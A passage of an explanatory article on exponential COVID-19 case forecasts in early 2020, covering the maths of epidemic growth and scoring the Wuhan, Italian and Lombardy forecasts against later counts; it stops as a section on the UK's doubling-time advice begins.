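# Exponential forecasts of COVID-19 cases in early 2020: why they worked, why they broke, and what that means for forecasting AI

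## What is an exponential fit, and when does an epidemic follow one?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors first noticed it in December 2019 as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, in China's Hubei province. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 29 March, nearly 200 countries and territories had reported a total of 657,140 confirmed cases and 29,957 deaths, according to *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021).

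In early 2020, epidemiologists, government advisers and many amateurs tried to predict how many COVID-19 cases would come next. The simplest tool they had was the exponential fit, a curve of constant percentage growth matched to recent case counts. It usually predicted the next week quite well, but over two months it could predict more cases than there were people. Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite the episode, some as a reason to take steep trends seriously while the numbers are still small, others as a reminder that such trends end. Whether it supports either conclusion depends on why the fit worked, which depends on how epidemics grow.

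### Counts, slopes and doubling times

A confirmed case is a person who has tested positive or been diagnosed, and whom a health authority has counted. An infection is a person who has the virus, whether or not anybody knows. The ascertainment rate is the share of infections that become confirmed cases. In early 2020, a great many infections were never counted.

Dashboards showed confirmed cases in three ways. The daily count is the number of new cases each day. The cumulative count is the running total, which can only go up. The active count is the running total minus everyone who has recovered or died, so it falls when recoveries and deaths outnumber new cases. While growth is exponential, the choice of count matters little for forecasting because all three soon grow at the same rate. If the cumulative count follows C(0)e^(rt), then new cases per day are the slope of that curve, r × C(0)e^(rt),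 which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. The cumulative count looks smoother partly because each day's figure includes all the earlier daily counts, but this also means that old errors stay in it and a slowdown takes longer to show.

In that formula, C(0) is the count at the start, t is time in days and r is the growth rate. Counts multiply by e^r each day, so an r of 0.23 means growth of about 26% a day. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r, or about 3 days when r is 0.23.

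Taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line, ln C(t) = ln C(0) + rt, with slope r. On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. Steady percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line. If the line bends down, the growth rate is falling, even if the counts are still rising quickly. To fit an exponential, an analyst can run an ordinary least-squares regression on the logs of the counts or use Poisson regression, a related method that allows for the randomness of small counts.

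Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every 3 days. Ten days later it has 100 × 2^(10/3), or about 1,000. After 30 days it has 102,400. After 60 days, or twenty doublings, the projection reaches 104,857,600, more than the population of Italy or the UK.

The effect of a small error in the slope also compounds over time. If the true doubling time is 3.5 days and the forecaster uses 3, the ten-day forecast is 1,000 cases when the true number is about 725, and a hospital manager could still plan with that. At 60 days, the same error gives a forecast of 105 million cases when the true number is roughly 14 million. So even if the growth rate stayed constant, a forecast with a slightly wrong slope would be useful for next week but far off for two months ahead.

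A log plot also helps catch a bad fit. In late January 2020, Li and colleagues at the Chinese Center for Disease Control published the first peer-reviewed estimate of the epidemic's speed, a doubling time of 7.4 days, based on the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan. In *Small Data, Big Time* (2021), Zhao fitted a plain log-linear model to the same curve for the same dates, 10 December to 4 January, and got 3.7 days, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 5.1. On a log plot, a line with a 7.4-day doubling time visibly misses the points. Li and colleagues had used a more elaborate transmission model, and Zhao complains that nobody seems to have plotted its output over the data.

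Fitting the line still requires a judgement about where to start and stop it. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, simulated an outbreak whose true initial growth rate was 0.547 a week, then fitted exponentials to the first three weeks, the first four, and so on up to the peak in week 13. Chance strongly affected the estimates from short windows. Long windows included weeks when growth had already slowed, which lowered the estimate. Ma concludes that there is no reliable way to choose the window. Pellis and colleagues applied the same rule to every European country with more than 1,000 cases by 27 March 2020, fitting the nine days after its running total reached 20. The estimated doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average of just under 3.

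### Where the exponential comes from

The standard derivation uses the simplest model of an epidemic, the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, I are infected and can pass the virus on, and the rest are removed, meaning they have recovered with immunity or died. The model assumes that people mix at random. An infected person would infect β people a day if everyone else were susceptible, and a fraction γ of the infected stop being infectious each day, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days.

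New infections per day are then β × I × S/N, because only a fraction S/N of the people an infected person meets can still catch the virus. Subtract those who stop being infectious and the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − γI = (βS/N − γ) I.

At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the bracket is close to the constant β − γ. A quantity changes exponentially when its rate of change is a constant multiple of itself, so I(t) = I(0)e^((β−γ)t). The growth rate r is therefore β − γ, the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Ma shows that adding a fourth group, people who are infected but not yet infectious, changes the formula for r but keeps the early growth exponential.

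Under the same equation, exponential growth eventually ends because fewer people remain to be infected. With an infectious period of 5 days, γ is 0.2, and a doubling time of 3 days then makes β about 0.43. Once a tenth of the population has had the virus, the bracketed term has dropped from 0.23 to 0.19 and the doubling time has risen to 3.7 days. Growth stops when S/N falls to γ/β, here a little under half. Epidemiologists call this slowing saturation, and it comes very late. Italy locked down on 9 March 2020 with 7,375 confirmed cases, about one for every 8,000 inhabitants. Even if true infections were a hundred times higher, nearly 99% of Italians could still catch the virus, so saturation does not explain why growth slowed in Italy that month.

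### One growth rate, several values of R

Public discussion in 2020 was mostly about the reproduction number R, the average number of people one infected person infects, rather than the growth rate r. R0 is the value of R when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. In the SIR model, an infected person infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. Since the early growth rate is r = β − γ, it follows that R0 = 1 + r/γ.

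R measures how many people each infected person infects, but not how quickly. If R is 2, cases double every three days when each round of infection takes three days, and every fortnight when it takes a fortnight. An analyst can estimate the growth rate r from the case curve alone, but to get R from r they must also assume a distribution for the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* sets out this relationship formally.

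The distribution matters as well as its average. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, worked out the general rule. Let g(a) be the share of onward infections that happen a days after a person's own infection. Then

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da.

The factor e^(−ra) appears because, in a growing epidemic, fewer people were infected a days ago than today. If intervals follow an exponential distribution with mean T, as in the SIR model, the integral gives R = 1 + rT. If every interval is exactly T, it gives R = e^(rT), the highest R for any distribution with that mean. Varied intervals imply a lower R for the same growth rate because early infections start their own chains sooner, which speeds up growth by more than late infections slow it.

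The choice of method sometimes makes little difference to the estimated reproduction number. For the 1918 influenza in American cities, with r at 0.20 a day and a mean interval of 2.85 days, Wallinga and Lipsitch got 1.57 from the SIR formula, 1.73 from intervals observed in Japanese households, and 1.77 as the upper bound. But for hepatitis C, where the mean interval is around 20 years, the SIR formula gave 2.9 and the upper bound was 6.8.

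For COVID-19, the early growth rate alone didn't determine R0. Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day fitted R0 values from 2 to 5, depending mainly on how much the virus spreads before symptoms appear, which nobody knew well. The same R0 can also fit different growth rates. The much-quoted early estimate of 2.2 came from a doubling time of 7.4 days and long generation intervals that researchers had borrowed from SARS, a related disease. A doubling time of 3.5 days with shorter intervals also gives 2.2. Anyone who planned around the 2.2 alone could have misjudged the speed of growth by a factor of two.

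The growth rate r is enough to forecast next week's case count, but only R gives the share of transmission that a country must prevent to stop growth. That share is half if R is 2 and three quarters if R is 4.

### What has to stay constant

A straight line on the log plot needs several things to stay put at the same time.

The first is behaviour, because β and γ stay constant only if people go on meeting one another as often as before and infected people stay in circulation for as long as before. School closures, lockdowns, faster isolation of cases and ordinary caution all lower r. Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues (2020), in *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19*, expected an exponential phase of 15 to 20 days without distancing. Hospital patients in Wuhan had taken 17 to 21 days on average from falling ill to death or discharge, and they reasoned that recoveries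 would be negligible until then. That limit looks too short, because recoveries in the SIR model lower the growth rate from β to β − γ but do not stop the growth from being exponential.

An epidemic grows exponentially only while few people are immune. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* cites a rule of thumb from White and Pagano that growth should be treated as exponential only while total infections stay below the square root of the population. For a country of 60 million, that is about 7,700 infections. This limit is far stricter than the one the SIR model gives, since well over 99.9% of the population is still susceptible at that point. The rule is a cautious guide to where to stop fitting, but it would be much too early as a prediction of where the curve will bend.

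Most infections must also be local. When a country's first cases are returning travellers, its case count depends on air travel and other countries' epidemics. In data up to 15 March, Weber, Iannelli and Gonçalves (2020), in *Trend analysis of the COVID-19 pandemic in China*, found that several countries, including Germany, the UK and the US, had a dormant phase of mostly imported cases, then clear exponential growth once the virus was spreading between residents. Other countries began growing exponentially almost at once. An exponential fitted across both phases mixes two different processes, so its slope doesn't give the growth rate of either.

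The fourth requirement, a constant ascertainment rate, can be met even if the rate is very low. If health authorities find a fixed share k of infections, the logarithm of the count is ln k + ln I(0) + rt, so k changes the line's height but not its slope. Finding one infection in ten gives a line parallel to the one from finding them all. A constant delay between infection and appearance in the count doesn't change the slope either, because it only shifts the line to the right. So an analyst in March 2020 could know the doubling time quite well while having little idea how many people had the virus. Pellis and colleagues checked the growth in confirmed cases against Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which depend much less on testing policy, and found that admissions grew about as fast.

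A change in the share of infections that are counted distorts the fitted growth rate. Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January, while hospitals across the city were filling up. Local disease-control staff did not yet have approved test kits. An exponential fitted to those counts has a growth rate of zero.

The last requirement is enough cases for chance to average out. One infected person may infect nobody or many people, and with only a dozen cases that variation determines the slope of the fit. Zhao found an example in an influential *Lancet* paper by Wu and colleagues, published on 31 January 2020, which estimated a doubling time of 6.4 days, with an interval of 5.8 to 7.1. The paper described a sample of 78 cases that travellers had carried out of Wuhan, but only 17 of them met its own cut-off date. Zhao fitted a simple exponential to those 17 and got a doubling time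 of 5.9 days, with an interval of 3.4 to 15.7. Adding the next four days of data reduced the estimate to 3.9 days.

Where these requirements roughly held, the data followed a straight line on a log scale. Bertozzi and colleagues fitted exponentials to the first 15 to 20 days of data from Italy, Germany, France, Spain, the UK and the US. The fits were good, and the doubling times were similar. Japan and South Korea, which they plotted for comparison, showed no exponential growth.

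### Growth that slows from the start

Before 2020, epidemiologists had good reason to doubt the textbook account, in which an epidemic left alone grows exponentially until immunity builds up. Reported AIDS cases in the United States, for instance, had grown roughly with the cube of time. Cubic growth is fast, but it is sub-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate falls year after year.

Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, proposed a way to measure the departure. They added one parameter to the exponential equation:

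C′(t) = r C(t)^p.

In the equation C′ = rC^p, C is the cumulative count, C′ is the number of new cases per unit of time, r is a constant, and p, called the deceleration of growth, is a number between 0 and 1. With p = 1 the equation is the ordinary exponential. With p = 0 the number of new cases is the same every day. With p = 1/2 daily cases rise linearly and the total rises with the square of time. The percentage growth rate is r/C^(1−p). When p is below 1, this rate shrinks as the total climbs, and the doubling time, which is constant in an exponential, lengthens roughly in proportion to the time elapsed. For p < 1, the exact solution is C(t) = [r(1−p)t + C(0)^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p)).

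A small departure from exponential growth makes a large difference over time. If the earlier example of 100 cases starts at the same growth rate of 0.23 a day, but with p at 0.9, there are about 800 cases after ten days, where the exponential gives 1,000. A few late laboratory reports could hide that difference. After 60 days there are about 600,000 cases, where the exponential gives 105 million. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated 500 outbreaks with p even closer to 1, at 0.96. They fitted both models to the first three generations of infection and forecast the next three. The exponential forecasts diverged from the simulated outbreaks within a few generations.

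Viboud and colleagues fitted their model to about twenty historical outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61. The value was 0.98 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, 0.95 for a 1972 smallpox outbreak in Khulna, Bangladesh, and 0.85 for the Bombay plague of 1905. At the slow end, it was about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan, 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay, and 0.14 for Ebola in the Liberian district of Bomi. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2016) studied 21 outbreaks of eight diseases and found a median p of 0.57. Their model fitted consistently better than the exponential, and they concluded that sub-exponential growth is the normal case.

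They proposed three mechanisms and simulated each. In the first, people live in households inside small communities, so an infected person's contacts are largely one another's contacts, and many of them have already been infected. In the second, people grow more careful as the outbreak goes on. In the third, people mix slightly less than randomly. Each mechanism slowed growth below exponential within three to five generations and gradually lowered the reproduction number towards 1, with hardly anyone immune and no government measures. Case counts alone cannot show which of the three is responsible.

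The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a whole looked exponential at first. Viboud and colleagues found that it was made up of district outbreaks that started at different times, each growing sub-exponentially. Cases across a region can therefore look exponential because the disease keeps reaching new places, even while growth in every place is already slowing.

The claim that sub-exponential growth is normal rests on a convenience sample, and 13 of the 21 outbreaks in the second paper are Ebola, which spreads by close contact. A two-parameter curve also always fits at least as well as the one-parameter curve it contains, though Viboud and colleagues did test whether the improvement was real. The estimates are imprecise. For Guéckédou in Guinea, where the Ebola epidemic probably began, the interval for p ran from 0.31 to 1.0, and the estimate for influenza in San Francisco is 0.98 in the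 first paper but 0.8 to 0.9 in the second. Viboud and colleagues thought sub-exponential growth was most likely for diseases that are not airborne. For a new respiratory virus in a population without immunity, the best single precedent was the 1918 influenza, whose growth was close to exponential. A forecaster in January 2020 therefore had fair grounds to start with an exponential, but much weaker grounds to extend it for two months.

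Weber and colleagues found no exponential phase in any Chinese province in the first large COVID-19 dataset. Cumulative cases grew as a power of time, with an exponent between 1 and 2. But their data start on 22 January, the day before Wuhan locked down, so nearly the whole series comes from a country already under strict control. It therefore doesn't settle whether an uncontrolled epidemic grows exponentially. Europe's case counts took off a month later, several weeks before similar measures began.

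### Wuhan, Italy and the UK, January to March 2020

Zhao gives the dates for Wuhan up to the lockdown, and Pellis and colleagues give the later ones.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's Municipal Health Commission reports 27 cases of viral pneumonia. |
| 5 January 2020 | The Commission's count reaches 59. It reports no clear evidence that the disease passes between people. |
| 9 January | Chinese officials confirm that the cause is a new coronavirus. |
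| 11 January | The official count drops to 41 and stays there until after the 16th. |
| 20 January | The authorities tell the public that the virus spreads from person to person. Wuhan has 198 confirmed cases. |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down with 425 confirmed cases. The measures extend across Hubei by the next day. |
| Early February | Reported cases in Hubei peak, about two weeks after the lockdown. |
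| 22–23 February | Italy imposes local lockdowns and closes universities in the north. |
| 5 March | Italy closes schools nationwide. |
| 9 March | Italy locks down the whole country, with 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths. |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic. |
| 13 March | The UK tells people with symptoms to isolate at home, and tests them only if they later need hospital care. |
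| 20 March | The UK closes pubs and restaurants. |
| 23–24 March | The UK begins its first national lockdown. |
| 29 March | Italy's epidemic appears to be slowing. |

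## How did the exponential forecasts of early 2020 turn out?

We can score an old forecast from the last day of data it used, the date it was for, the number it predicted, and the number health authorities later counted. Errors in an exponential forecast multiply, so the natural score is the ratio of the predicted number to the counted one. A ratio of 2 means the forecast was double the count.

Many of the well-known numbers of early 2020 are harder to score because they were projections. Unlike a forecast of what will happen, a projection describes what would happen under stated conditions, usually that nobody would do anything to slow the virus. Governments and ordinary people soon did, so a projection's ratio mixes the model's error with the effect of their actions, and the two can't be separated using the ratio alone.

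### Infections in Wuhan

On 24 January 2020, the day after Wuhan locked down, *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2020) predicted 191,529 infections in the city by 4 February, with a prediction interval of 132,751 to 273,649. On 22 January, all of Hubei province had 444 confirmed cases.

They used the SIR model with an added group for people who are infected but not yet infectious, linked Wuhan to other Chinese cities and to foreign countries through airline bookings, and fitted the model to cases reported up to 21 January. The fit depended heavily on the cases outside Wuhan. If travellers leaving a city are a random sample of its people, and other places detect every infected arrival, then exported cases show how common the infection is at home, even if the city itself finds few cases. From this the team estimated an ascertainment rate of 5.1% in Wuhan, or about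 twenty infections for every confirmed case.

The model was more complex than a simple exponential curve, but with no control measures and nearly everyone susceptible, its infections grow roughly exponentially. In the fitted model, a person becomes infectious after four days and then infects 1.07 others a day for 3.6 days, which implies a doubling time of about 2.7 days. The preprint also contains two simpler estimates of the doubling time. One is 4.1 days, based on the confirmed counts and an assumed start in mid-December. The other is 2.3 days, based on the model's own epidemic sizes on 1 and 21 January. Over the 14 days of the forecast, infections multiply by 11 with a 4.1-day doubling time and by 68 with a 2.3-day one.

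Hubei's health commission had counted 8,351 confirmed cases in Wuhan by the end of 4 February. The preprint's forecast of 191,529 was for infections, and the forecasters estimated that only 5.1% of infections were being detected. Together these imply about 9,800 confirmed cases, 1.2 times the official count. Dividing 191,529 by the official count gives a ratio of 23, but that compares infections with confirmed cases. The preprint is unclear about whether the 191,529 are all infections since 1 January or only the people infected at that moment. If they are only the people infected at that moment, the total since January would be nearer 280,000, which implies about 14,000 confirmed cases, 1.7 times the official count.

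Either ratio looks good for a two-week forecast, but the agreement is weak evidence for the model. Read and colleagues assumed no interventions and unchanged travel, and the lockdown had made both assumptions false by the time the preprint appeared. Infections after 23 January should therefore have been fewer than projected. But hospitals were also finding a larger share of the infected, which raised the official count, an error in the opposite direction. Many of the people confirmed by 4 February had also caught the virus before the lockdown, so the count could not yet show much of the lockdown's effect.

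Nobody counted infections directly at the time. After the first wave, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention tested Wuhan residents for antibodies and found them in 4.43%, which implies roughly half a million infections in a city of 11 million. That estimate is uncertain and covers the whole wave, but it suggests that the forecast of 190,000 infections by early February may have been the right order of magnitude.

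The team revised the estimate within days, after adding one more day of case reports. The revised numbers appear in the journal version, *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2021). R0 fell from 3.8 to 3.11, outside the first version's interval of 3.6 to 4.0, and the new interval was 2.39 to 4.13. Estimated infections since 1 January nearly doubled, from 11,341 by 21 January to 21,022 by 22 January, though one day's growth at the first model's rate would have added only about 30%. The first intervals were clearly much too narrow. Looking back, Read and colleagues cite as a weakness that their method allowed for chance in the reporting of cases but treated the epidemic itself as a smooth curve.

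The revision also replaced the 4 February forecast with one for 29 January, when it projected that 105,077 people would be currently infected. The team warned that this would be "a gross overestimate" if transmission had fallen. They could check the model against confirmed cases from 23 to 29 January, which it had not been fitted to. Its projections were too low for Hubei and for other Chinese cities, and about right for cases exported abroad. Although the model assumed no control measures, it underestimated the official count in the first week of the strictest lockdown of the pandemic so far. The team suggests faster transmission as one possible reason, and faster detection, more testing or a changed case definition as others.

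### Cases and intensive care beds in Italy

In mid-March 2020, two researchers in Italy published a forecast in *The Lancet* based on a plain exponential curve. They fitted it to the number of people currently infected, which the health ministry had published daily since 21 February, and got a growth rate of 0.225 a day, or a doubling time of 3.1 days. The curve followed the data closely for the first 17 days. They wrote that if the trend held, Italy would have more than 30,000 infected patients by 15 March. On 11 March, Italy had a total of 12,462 confirmed cases.

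On 15 March, Italy had 20,603 people currently positive and 24,747 total cases, according to the Civil Protection Department's daily bulletins, *Coronavirus* (2020). The *Lancet* paper's forecast of 30,000 for that day was therefore about 1.5 times the number currently positive and 1.2 times the total. The paper describes its count as active patients, but the total is probably the fairer comparison, because four days of exponential growth at 0.225 a day from the 12,462 total cases of 11 March gives about 30,700. The total passed 30,000 two days late, when the department announced 31,506 cases on 17 March. The number currently positive was still 28,710 on 18 March, according to the Ministero della Salute's *Covid-19* (2020), and passed 30,000 the next day.

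The beds forecast did worse. Italy had about 5,200 intensive care beds, and the two researchers assumed that half of them could go to COVID-19 patients. An exponential curve with the same growth rate fitted intensive care numbers up to 8 March and reached the limit of 2,600 on 14 March. The Ministero della Salute reported 1,518 patients in intensive care that day, so the forecast was 1.7 times the actual number. The ministry's count passed 2,600 on 20 March, six days later than forecast, when it reached 2,655.

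Part of that error was visible before the paper came out. A line that reaches 2,600 on 14 March is at about 1,320 on 11 March, but the paper gives the true figure for 11 March as 1,028. The line was already almost 30% too high three days after the last point in the fit, and the national lockdown of 9 March could hardly have affected intensive care by then. The paper's conclusion gives a looser version of the forecast, more than 2,500 beds within a week. There were 2,257 patients a week after 11 March, so that version was only about 10% too high.

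For a hospital manager, expecting a bed shortage six days too early is a much smaller mistake than expecting it six days too late. The forecast got the direction right, and Italy needed every one of those beds within a week after the forecast date.

The paper also contains a longer-range forecast that Italy would need about 4,000 intensive care beds at the peak, some four weeks after 11 March. This was its most accurate forecast, and it did not use the exponential. The two researchers assumed that infections in Italy would level off at about the same number as in Hubei, which has a slightly smaller population and where about 38,000 people had been infected before new cases fell almost to zero. About 10% of active patients were in intensive care in early March, and 10% of 38,000 is roughly 4,000.

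Intensive care numbers in Italy peaked at 4,068 on 3 April and fell the next day for the first time, as the Bangkok Post reported in *Italy cheers first drop in critical virus patients* (2020). The forecast was within about 2% of that peak and about five days off on the date. The number was close because two errors of about a factor of two cancelled. On 3 April the Civil Protection Department had 85,388 people currently positive, over twice the Hubei figure used in the forecast, and under 5% of them were in intensive care, about half the assumed share.

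The Hubei comparison also relied on an assumption about the effect of control measures, which an exponential leaves out. Hubei's curve had flattened under a severe lockdown, and the two researchers conceded that other countries were unlikely to take similar measures. By borrowing Hubei's peak, they in effect forecast that Italy's measures would work about as well. They also suggested from this comparison that new infections might start to fall within three or four days of 11 March. The total did drop below the exponential at about that time, but daily new cases kept rising. Megna (2020), in *First month of the epidemic caused by COVID-19 in Italy*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the data up to 30 March and put the peak of new cases on 27 March.

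### Lombardy with and without measures

The widest gap between two forecasts from the same data came from Lombardy, the region around Milan. On 13 March the medical journal *JAMA* published a commentary by Grasselli and colleagues, doctors coordinating the region's intensive care, who used admissions up to 7 March to make projections for 20 March. A linear model, which adds the same number of patients each day, projected 869 patients. An exponential model projected 14,542, according to *Doctors*, by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that reports on infectious disease. The region had about 720 intensive care beds before the epidemic, and its hospitals had opened another 482 in the first 18 days.

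On 20 March, Lombardy had 1,050 people in intensive care, according to the Civil Protection bulletin in Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. The projection was for admissions, but this figure leaves out patients who had already died or recovered. Grasselli's group later described 1,591 patients admitted to intensive care in Lombardy between 20 February and 18 March. Compared with that count, which ends two days before the target date, the linear model's projection was too low by almost half and the exponential model's was about nine times too high.

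The linear forecast was more accurate, but nobody had a good reason to believe it. Epidemics don't add a fixed number of patients a day, and a straight line through data that had been curving upwards for two weeks was bound to run low at first. It came closer because growth in admissions slowed a great deal in those thirteen days, which the linear model could not have predicted.

The observed number may also understate the need, because hospitals could admit only as many patients as they had beds for. *A bivariate prediction approach for adapting the health care system response* gives Lombardy's intensive care capacity as 842 beds at the start and about 1,755 by mid-April. The region's intensive care count peaked at 1,381 on 3 April. If 5,000 people had needed a ventilator on 20 March, that day's statistics would have looked much the same. Intensive care specialists in Italy were already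 discussing whom to turn away. So the exponential overstated the need by at most a factor of nine, and possibly by less. It is hard to believe, though, that unmet need was large enough to make the forecast of 14,542 correct.

Grasselli and colleagues called their projections hypothetical and did not offer the exponential figure as a prediction that hospitals should plan to meet. They concluded that "increasing ICU capacity is simply not enough" and that only stronger containment could prevent a collapse. The exact number hardly mattered to that argument, since no region could build beds twenty times faster than it already was.

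Guzzetta, Poletti and colleagues (2020) were more careful about the conditions of a second projection for Lombardy, *Potential short-term outcome of an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in Lombardy, Italy*. They estimated what would have happened between 9 and 28 March if nobody had intervened. They simulated a separate epidemic in each of 593 municipalities, home to 6.9 million people. Each simulation started with one infected person, ran until its case count matched the real count on 27 February, and then continued with R0 at 3.1. They assumed that 9.2% of infections would become reported cases and that 15% of reported cases would need intensive care. They projected 250,039 reported cases in under three weeks, with an interval of 147,717 to 459,890, and 37,194 patients in need of intensive care.

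The projection was never a forecast, because the paper appeared on 26 March, when the real epidemic was on a different course. Guzzetta and colleagues compared it with the 28,761 cases that Lombardy had recorded by 23 March, but the projection runs to 28 March. By then the total was 39,415, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus Lombardia, bollettino 28 marzo*. About 5,800 of those cases had been recorded by 8 March, which leaves roughly 33,600 for the three weeks. The projection is 7.4 times that number, and even the bottom of its interval is more than four times as high. The real figure also covers all of Lombardy, while the projection covers about two thirds of its population.

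The difference of more than 200,000 cases is not a reliable estimate of how many cases the lockdown prevented, because its size depends on the model. *Covid-19 epidemic in Italy* (Sebastiani, Massa and Riboli, 2020) found that Lombardy's cases fell below the path expected without measures about 7 to 10 days after the measures began, which is consistent with the lockdown preventing some cases. But at a 9.2% reporting rate, the projected 250,039 reported cases mean about 2.7 million infections, or nearly 40% of the people in those municipalities, within three weeks. People would probably have met each other less as infections spread, even without a lockdown. The tests would also have run short. Italy as a whole had carried out 477,359 swabs by 30 March, according to Megna, and the projection requires more than half that many positive results from one region.

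### People who did not extrapolate

The alternative in early 2020 was to ask experts what they expected. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed infectious-disease modellers in the United States thirteen times between February and May 2020, and reported the results in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States* (2022). They averaged the modellers' probabilities for different outcomes, weighting each modeller equally. This average was more consistently accurate than any single modeller, although at least one modeller usually beat it on a given question.

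The modellers still badly underestimated how fast US cases would grow in March. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 4,226 cases on 16 March and 122,653 on 29 March, a 29-fold increase in 13 days, or a doubling every 2.7 days. Experts surveyed at about the start of that period expected a total for 29 March several times smaller. A forecaster with no expertise who started from 4,226 and assumed the three-day doubling time then typical of Europe would have predicted about 85,000, which is about 30% too low but much closer than the experts' forecast. This was partly luck, because some of the growth came from American laboratories finally testing people in large numbers. But the experts also knew about the testing backlog, and they were asked to forecast reported cases.

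Forecasts based on judgement were also poor over longer horizons. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four quantities describing the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, and to give a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If people judged their uncertainty well, their ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the public's contained fewer, even among the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), which reports the results, concludes that the experts substantially underestimated the pandemic.

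Extrapolations were too high once growth slowed, while forecasts based on judgement were too low, both during fast growth and when they looked nine months ahead. An average of the two might have been more accurate than either, though nobody seems to have published one at the time.

### How the error grows with the horizon

The table below orders the forecasts by the number of days between the last data and the target date. The count for Read and colleagues includes only confirmed cases, so the table uses their prediction after applying the ascertainment rate.

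| Forecast | Days ahead | Predicted | Counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet*, total cases in Italy | 4 | 30,000 | 24,747 | 1.2 |
| *Lancet*, intensive care in Italy | 6 | 2,600 | 1,518 | 1.7 |
| Grasselli and colleagues, linear | 13 | 869 | 1,591 | 0.5 |
| Grasselli and colleagues, exponential | 13 | 14,542 | 1,591 | 9.1 |
| Read and colleagues | 14 | 9,800 | 8,351 | 1.2 |
| *Lancet*, peak beds by analogy with Hubei | 28 | 4,000 | 4,068 | 1.0 |
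| Guzzetta and colleagues, no measures | 30 | 250,039 | 33,600 | 7.4 |

The ratio does not rise steadily down the table. The two good results at longer horizons are largely due to errors that cancelled out. The rows also differ in country, quantity and method, so the next table uses a single exponential and changes only the target date. It starts from Italy's 12,462 cases on 11 March, projects them forward at the *Lancet* growth rate of 0.225, and compares the results with the official totals.

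| Date | Days ahead | Line | Counted | Ratio | Average shortfall in daily growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 4 | 30,700 | 24,747 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 17 March | 6 | 48,100 | 31,506 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 20 March | 9 | 94,400 | 47,021 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 30 March | 19 | 896,000 | 101,739 | 8.8 | 0.11 |
| 3 April | 23 | 2,200,000 | 119,827 | 18 | 0.13 |

On 18 April the line passes 60 million, the population of Italy.

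The last column explains the pattern. If h is the horizon in days and d is how far the true growth rate fell below the forecast rate, on average over those days, the ratio is e^(dh). If d had stayed at its first value of 0.05, the forecast for 3 April would have been about 3.4 times too high, a large error but one a cautious planner could allow for. It was 18 times too high because d more than doubled as Italy's growth slowed. A longer horizon compounds a small error in the slope, as in the 60-day example earlier, and also gives the slope more time to change.

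Errors in the growth rate compound predictably, so an analyst who knows the uncertainty in that rate can work out how the range of forecasts should widen. The argument over the UK's doubling time in March was about this kind of error. But the statistics of the fit don't show a coming change in the growth rate. Read and colleagues gave an interval for 4 February whose top was only about twice its bottom, after 14 days in which infections would have multiplied many times over. That interval reflected uncertainty about the model's parameters but assumed that they would stay constant.

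The exponential forecasts failed when the growth rate changed between the last data point and the target date, so the number of days ahead is only a rough guide to the risk of error. Forecasting 13 days ahead from 16 March was safe in the United States, where reported growth barely changed over that period, but forecasting 13 days ahead from 7 March was hopeless in Lombardy. Megna's S-shaped curve, fitted on 30 March when the slowdown was already in the data, predicted a final total for Italy of 234,000 cases, with an interval of 214,000 to 251,000. The actual total at the end of June, three months later, was about 240,000.

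Nobody in early March could have dated that change exactly, but Italians could see the measures being announced. If cases take 7 to 10 days to respond, as Sebastiani and colleagues found in Lombardy, a forecaster who followed the news could have kept using the old trend line for about a week, but had good reason to distrust it after that.

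## What did a wrong doubling time cost the UK in March 2020?

The Italian forecasts of early March started with about the right growth rate and failed when it changed, but the UK government's scientific advisers started with the wrong rate. Until 18 March 2020 they told ministers that cases were doubling every five to seven days, when they were actually doubling about every three. As a result, ministers had roughly a week less warning, and the planned measures looked stronger than they were. Fitting a simple exponential curve to current case counts helped correct the mistake.

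### The advice up to 18 March

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M, consisted mostly of university epidemiologists and sent SAGE statements its members had agreed on, under the name SPI-M-O.

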